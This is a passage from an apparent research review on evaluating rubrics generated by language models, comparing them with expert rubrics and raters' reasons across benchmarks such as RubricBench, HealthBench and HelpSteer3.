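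People agreed with the matcher on 79% of 200 sampled criteria, but most generated criteria match nothing, so a matcher that always answered "no match" might also agree with people most of the time. There is also no human score to compare with ReVeR's. Two annotators independently drafted every RubricBench rubric, but Zhang and colleagues report agreement only for the matching step, not between the drafts. ReVeR's 46.3 on instruction following is close to the best possible result if two experts would score 50 against each other, but poor if they would score 90.

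### Comparing scores instead of wording

Two rubrics can use different words and still rank responses in the same order. *Rubricon* tests whether a generated rubric ranks responses like an experts' rubric by having eight models answer each task and scoring the answers once with each rubric. It then compares the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

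The first four columns of the table show these correlations on professional tasks (ProfBench and PRBench), everyday consumer tasks (ACE) and health questions. The last column shows preference accuracy on RubricBench, counting only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10. QSRG is a rubric generator trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences between research reports.

| Rubrics | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | RubricBench |
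|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 57.5% |
| QSRG | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 52.9% |
| QSRG with extra context | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 52.4% |
| Rubricon | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 59.8% |

OpenRubrics is only 2.3 points behind Rubricon on preference accuracy, and each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the two look about equal on that measure. But on PRBench's finance and law tasks, the OpenRubrics rankings have almost no relation to the experts' rankings.

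The comparison favors Rubricon, which used GPT-5.1 and was given sample responses, along with experts' step-by-step reasoning on PRBench and expert-written answers on HealthBench. The OpenRubrics generator is a much smaller model built for a side-by-side judge, and it was given only the prompt. In the two QSRG rows, adding such context raised the correlation on PRBench from 0.23 to 0.35 with the same generator. Rubricon still leads clearly on ProfBench and ACE, where it had sample responses but no expert material.

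Closer agreement with expert rankings also seems to help in training. A Qwen3.5-9B policy trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5% higher on unseen HealthBench prompts than one trained on rubrics from the strongest rival method. That score is based on physicians' criteria, so the experiment shows that training on the rubrics helps a policy meet those criteria, but not that patients would prefer its answers.

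*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) measured similarity of wording, similarity of meaning and agreement of scores for the same rubrics. Its method finds health questions similar to the current one and shows the model physicians' rubrics for them. The table compares this method with other ways of getting rubrics from the same model, Qwen3-14B, on 300 HealthBench prompts. The first two measures run from 0 to 1, and the third is again Spearman's correlation.

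| Method | Wording | Meaning | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Random example rubrics | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Imitation training on physicians' rubrics | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Rubrics from similar questions | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Imitation training made the model's rubrics more similar to the physicians' in wording but less similar in meaning. Reinforcement learning, which directly rewarded similarity to the physicians' criteria, improved on plain prompting in both wording and meaning but produced the worst score agreement. Showing the model rubrics from similar questions did best on all three measures. It also cut the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed from 56% to 41%, though it made the rubrics more repetitive.

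One of Dhole's published rubrics suggests how a criterion can resemble an expert's and still score responses wrongly. HealthBench criteria can carry negative points for harmful behaviour. The prompted model wrote that a response "avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment" and gave this −2 points, so a response loses points for being careful. Several other criteria in the same rubric also have the wrong sign. Comparing the wording of criteria would hardly reveal such mistakes, but they probably explain part of why physicians' own answers averaged slightly below zero under rubrics from plain prompting.

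### Recovering the raters' reasons

Experts' criteria are a substitute for the thing a derived rubric is supposed to explain, which is why a particular rater chose a particular response. Chen and colleagues tried to test this more directly with RIGHTDIFF. They took HelpSteer3 pairs on which the human annotators agreed and had a model, Qwen3.7-Max, write out the differences and criteria behind each choice. They then measured how many of these reference reasons each version of their judge recovered:

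| Version of the judge | Preference accuracy | Reasons recovered | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 68.2% | 42.1% | 27.6% |
| Imitation only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Verdict plus reasons, added | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Full RIGHTDIFF reward | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

When the reward depended only on the verdict, accuracy rose by 0.6 points but the share of reasons recovered fell by 14.2 points, a decline that a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed. The same training had nearly doubled spurious correctness in the team's earlier experiment, so the pattern holds on a second set of references.

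Chen and colleagues describe the full reward as recovering the differences that humans actually use. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reasons, and the paper doesn't compare them with the justifications that HelpSteer3's own raters wrote. Qwen3.7-Max also comes from the same family as the teacher that wrote RIGHTDIFF's training examples, and it used the same format. A judge trained on those examples would naturally agree with it.

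The format may also exclude some genuine reasons. RIGHTDIFF usually treats length as immaterial, but almost a third of those justifications mention length or level of detail. If the references follow the same instructions, a judge that correctly identified a rater's preference for a shorter answer would get no credit for it, and its correct verdict could even count as spurious.

Reviewers' comments on drafts are a better record of reasons, since each one attaches a complaint or a compliment to a particular passage. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, derive rubrics from such comments instead of preference pairs:

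1. A model reads a set of commented drafts and writes an initial rubric.
2. Using the rubric, it predicts what the reviewer would say about each highlighted passage, and records which criteria it relied on.
3. A judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10 by whether it raises the same concern as the real comment, at the same level of detail.
4. The model revises the criteria that led to poor predictions. This repeats for ten rounds, and the version that does best on a separate set of drafts becomes the final rubric.

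The initial rubric for comments on students' research proposals had five criteria, all describing faults, such as missing citations and overly broad research questions. The final rubric had nine, including one for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and one for things the reviewer liked, such as well-formulated limitations. Preference labels on so few documents could not have shown this much about one reviewer.

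Across nine tasks, the average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the initial rubric and 4.93 after revision. Most of the improvement came from tasks with comments that a model had written from an existing rubric. On the six specialist tasks of this kind, the average rose from 1.41 to 4.15. The gains were much smaller on the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, presumably because real reviewers are less systematic than a model working from a rubric. Scores on those tasks rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays.

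The artificial comments do allow a direct check, because the rubric behind them is known. A judge model rated the learned rubrics, again out of 10, on how well they covered the known rubric (coverage) and how well they avoided unsuitable additions (precision). Revision raised coverage by 1.17 points on average and lowered precision by 0.19. Health accounts for more than half of the gain in coverage, with a rise of 3.80. This shows that the method can recover criteria from comments that follow a fixed list, but not whether human reviewers follow one.

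### Whether expert rubrics are the right standard

The RubricBench experts didn't label the pairs, and they may not want the same things as the people who did. Their procedure makes some disagreement likely, because they had to write yes/no items that didn't depend on any response, and the senior reviewer removed whatever was subjective or lacked consensus. Zhang and colleagues accept that the yes/no format may not suit tasks such as creative writing, where quality is a matter of degree. The procedure would also tend to remove real preferences, such as a rater's liking for a warm tone or a neat list. If a generated rubric includes such a preference, it counts as a hallucination in the matching score. Raters also disagree with one another, as the repeated ratings in several datasets show, and a single consensus rubric can't represent both sides.

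Expert rubrics also have faults. The Rubricon team left out ProfBench's chemistry tasks because some of the expert criteria were vague or demanded inconsistent numerical precision. Dhole found that physicians' answers to HealthBench questions earned only 37% of the available points under physicians' rubrics. The rubrics may be demanding, or the answers may have been hasty, but such a low score suggests that the rubrics don't simply record what physicians value.

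One of the physicians' rubrics in Dhole's paper has two criteria that nearly contradict each other. The question is from someone in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The rubric gives 7 points for saying that walking and light pressure may help a prolonged labour, and deducts 10 points for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A generated rubric that included only one of these criteria would lose recall, though it might be the better rubric.

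In the human study, people who followed the experts' criteria chose the labelled response in 92 of 100 pairs, which is the best reply to these objections. This would be very unlikely if experts and raters valued different things, and it suggests that the low accuracy of generated rubrics isn't just due to a difference of taste.

But the way Zhang and colleagues selected pairs weakens this reply. They looked for pairs in which polish or length favoured the rejected response, so pairs in which a rater chose a response for its length were less likely to be included. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether raters reward length, and experts and raters probably agree less than 92% of the time on ordinary data.

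Another reply is that a rubric shouldn't copy raters' weaknesses even if it could. This is right only for some uses. A developer auditing a dataset to learn what it rewards needs the raters' real reasons, including any preference for length, which an expert rubric would hide. A developer who wants a reward signal for medical answers has good reason to prefer physicians' standards to the public's taste, because patients often can't tell whether advice is safe. For tone or level of detail, the user is the authority.

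Some of the data for a better test may already exist, because RubricBench includes pairs from HelpSteer3. Where a pair has both an expert rubric and written justifications from raters, researchers could check how many of the raters' reasons appear in the expert rubric, then compare a generated rubric with both the reasons and the expert rubric. They would also need randomly drawn pairs, since the existing ones favour substance over polish. A second, independent expert rubric for each prompt would be needed to show how much agreement is possible.
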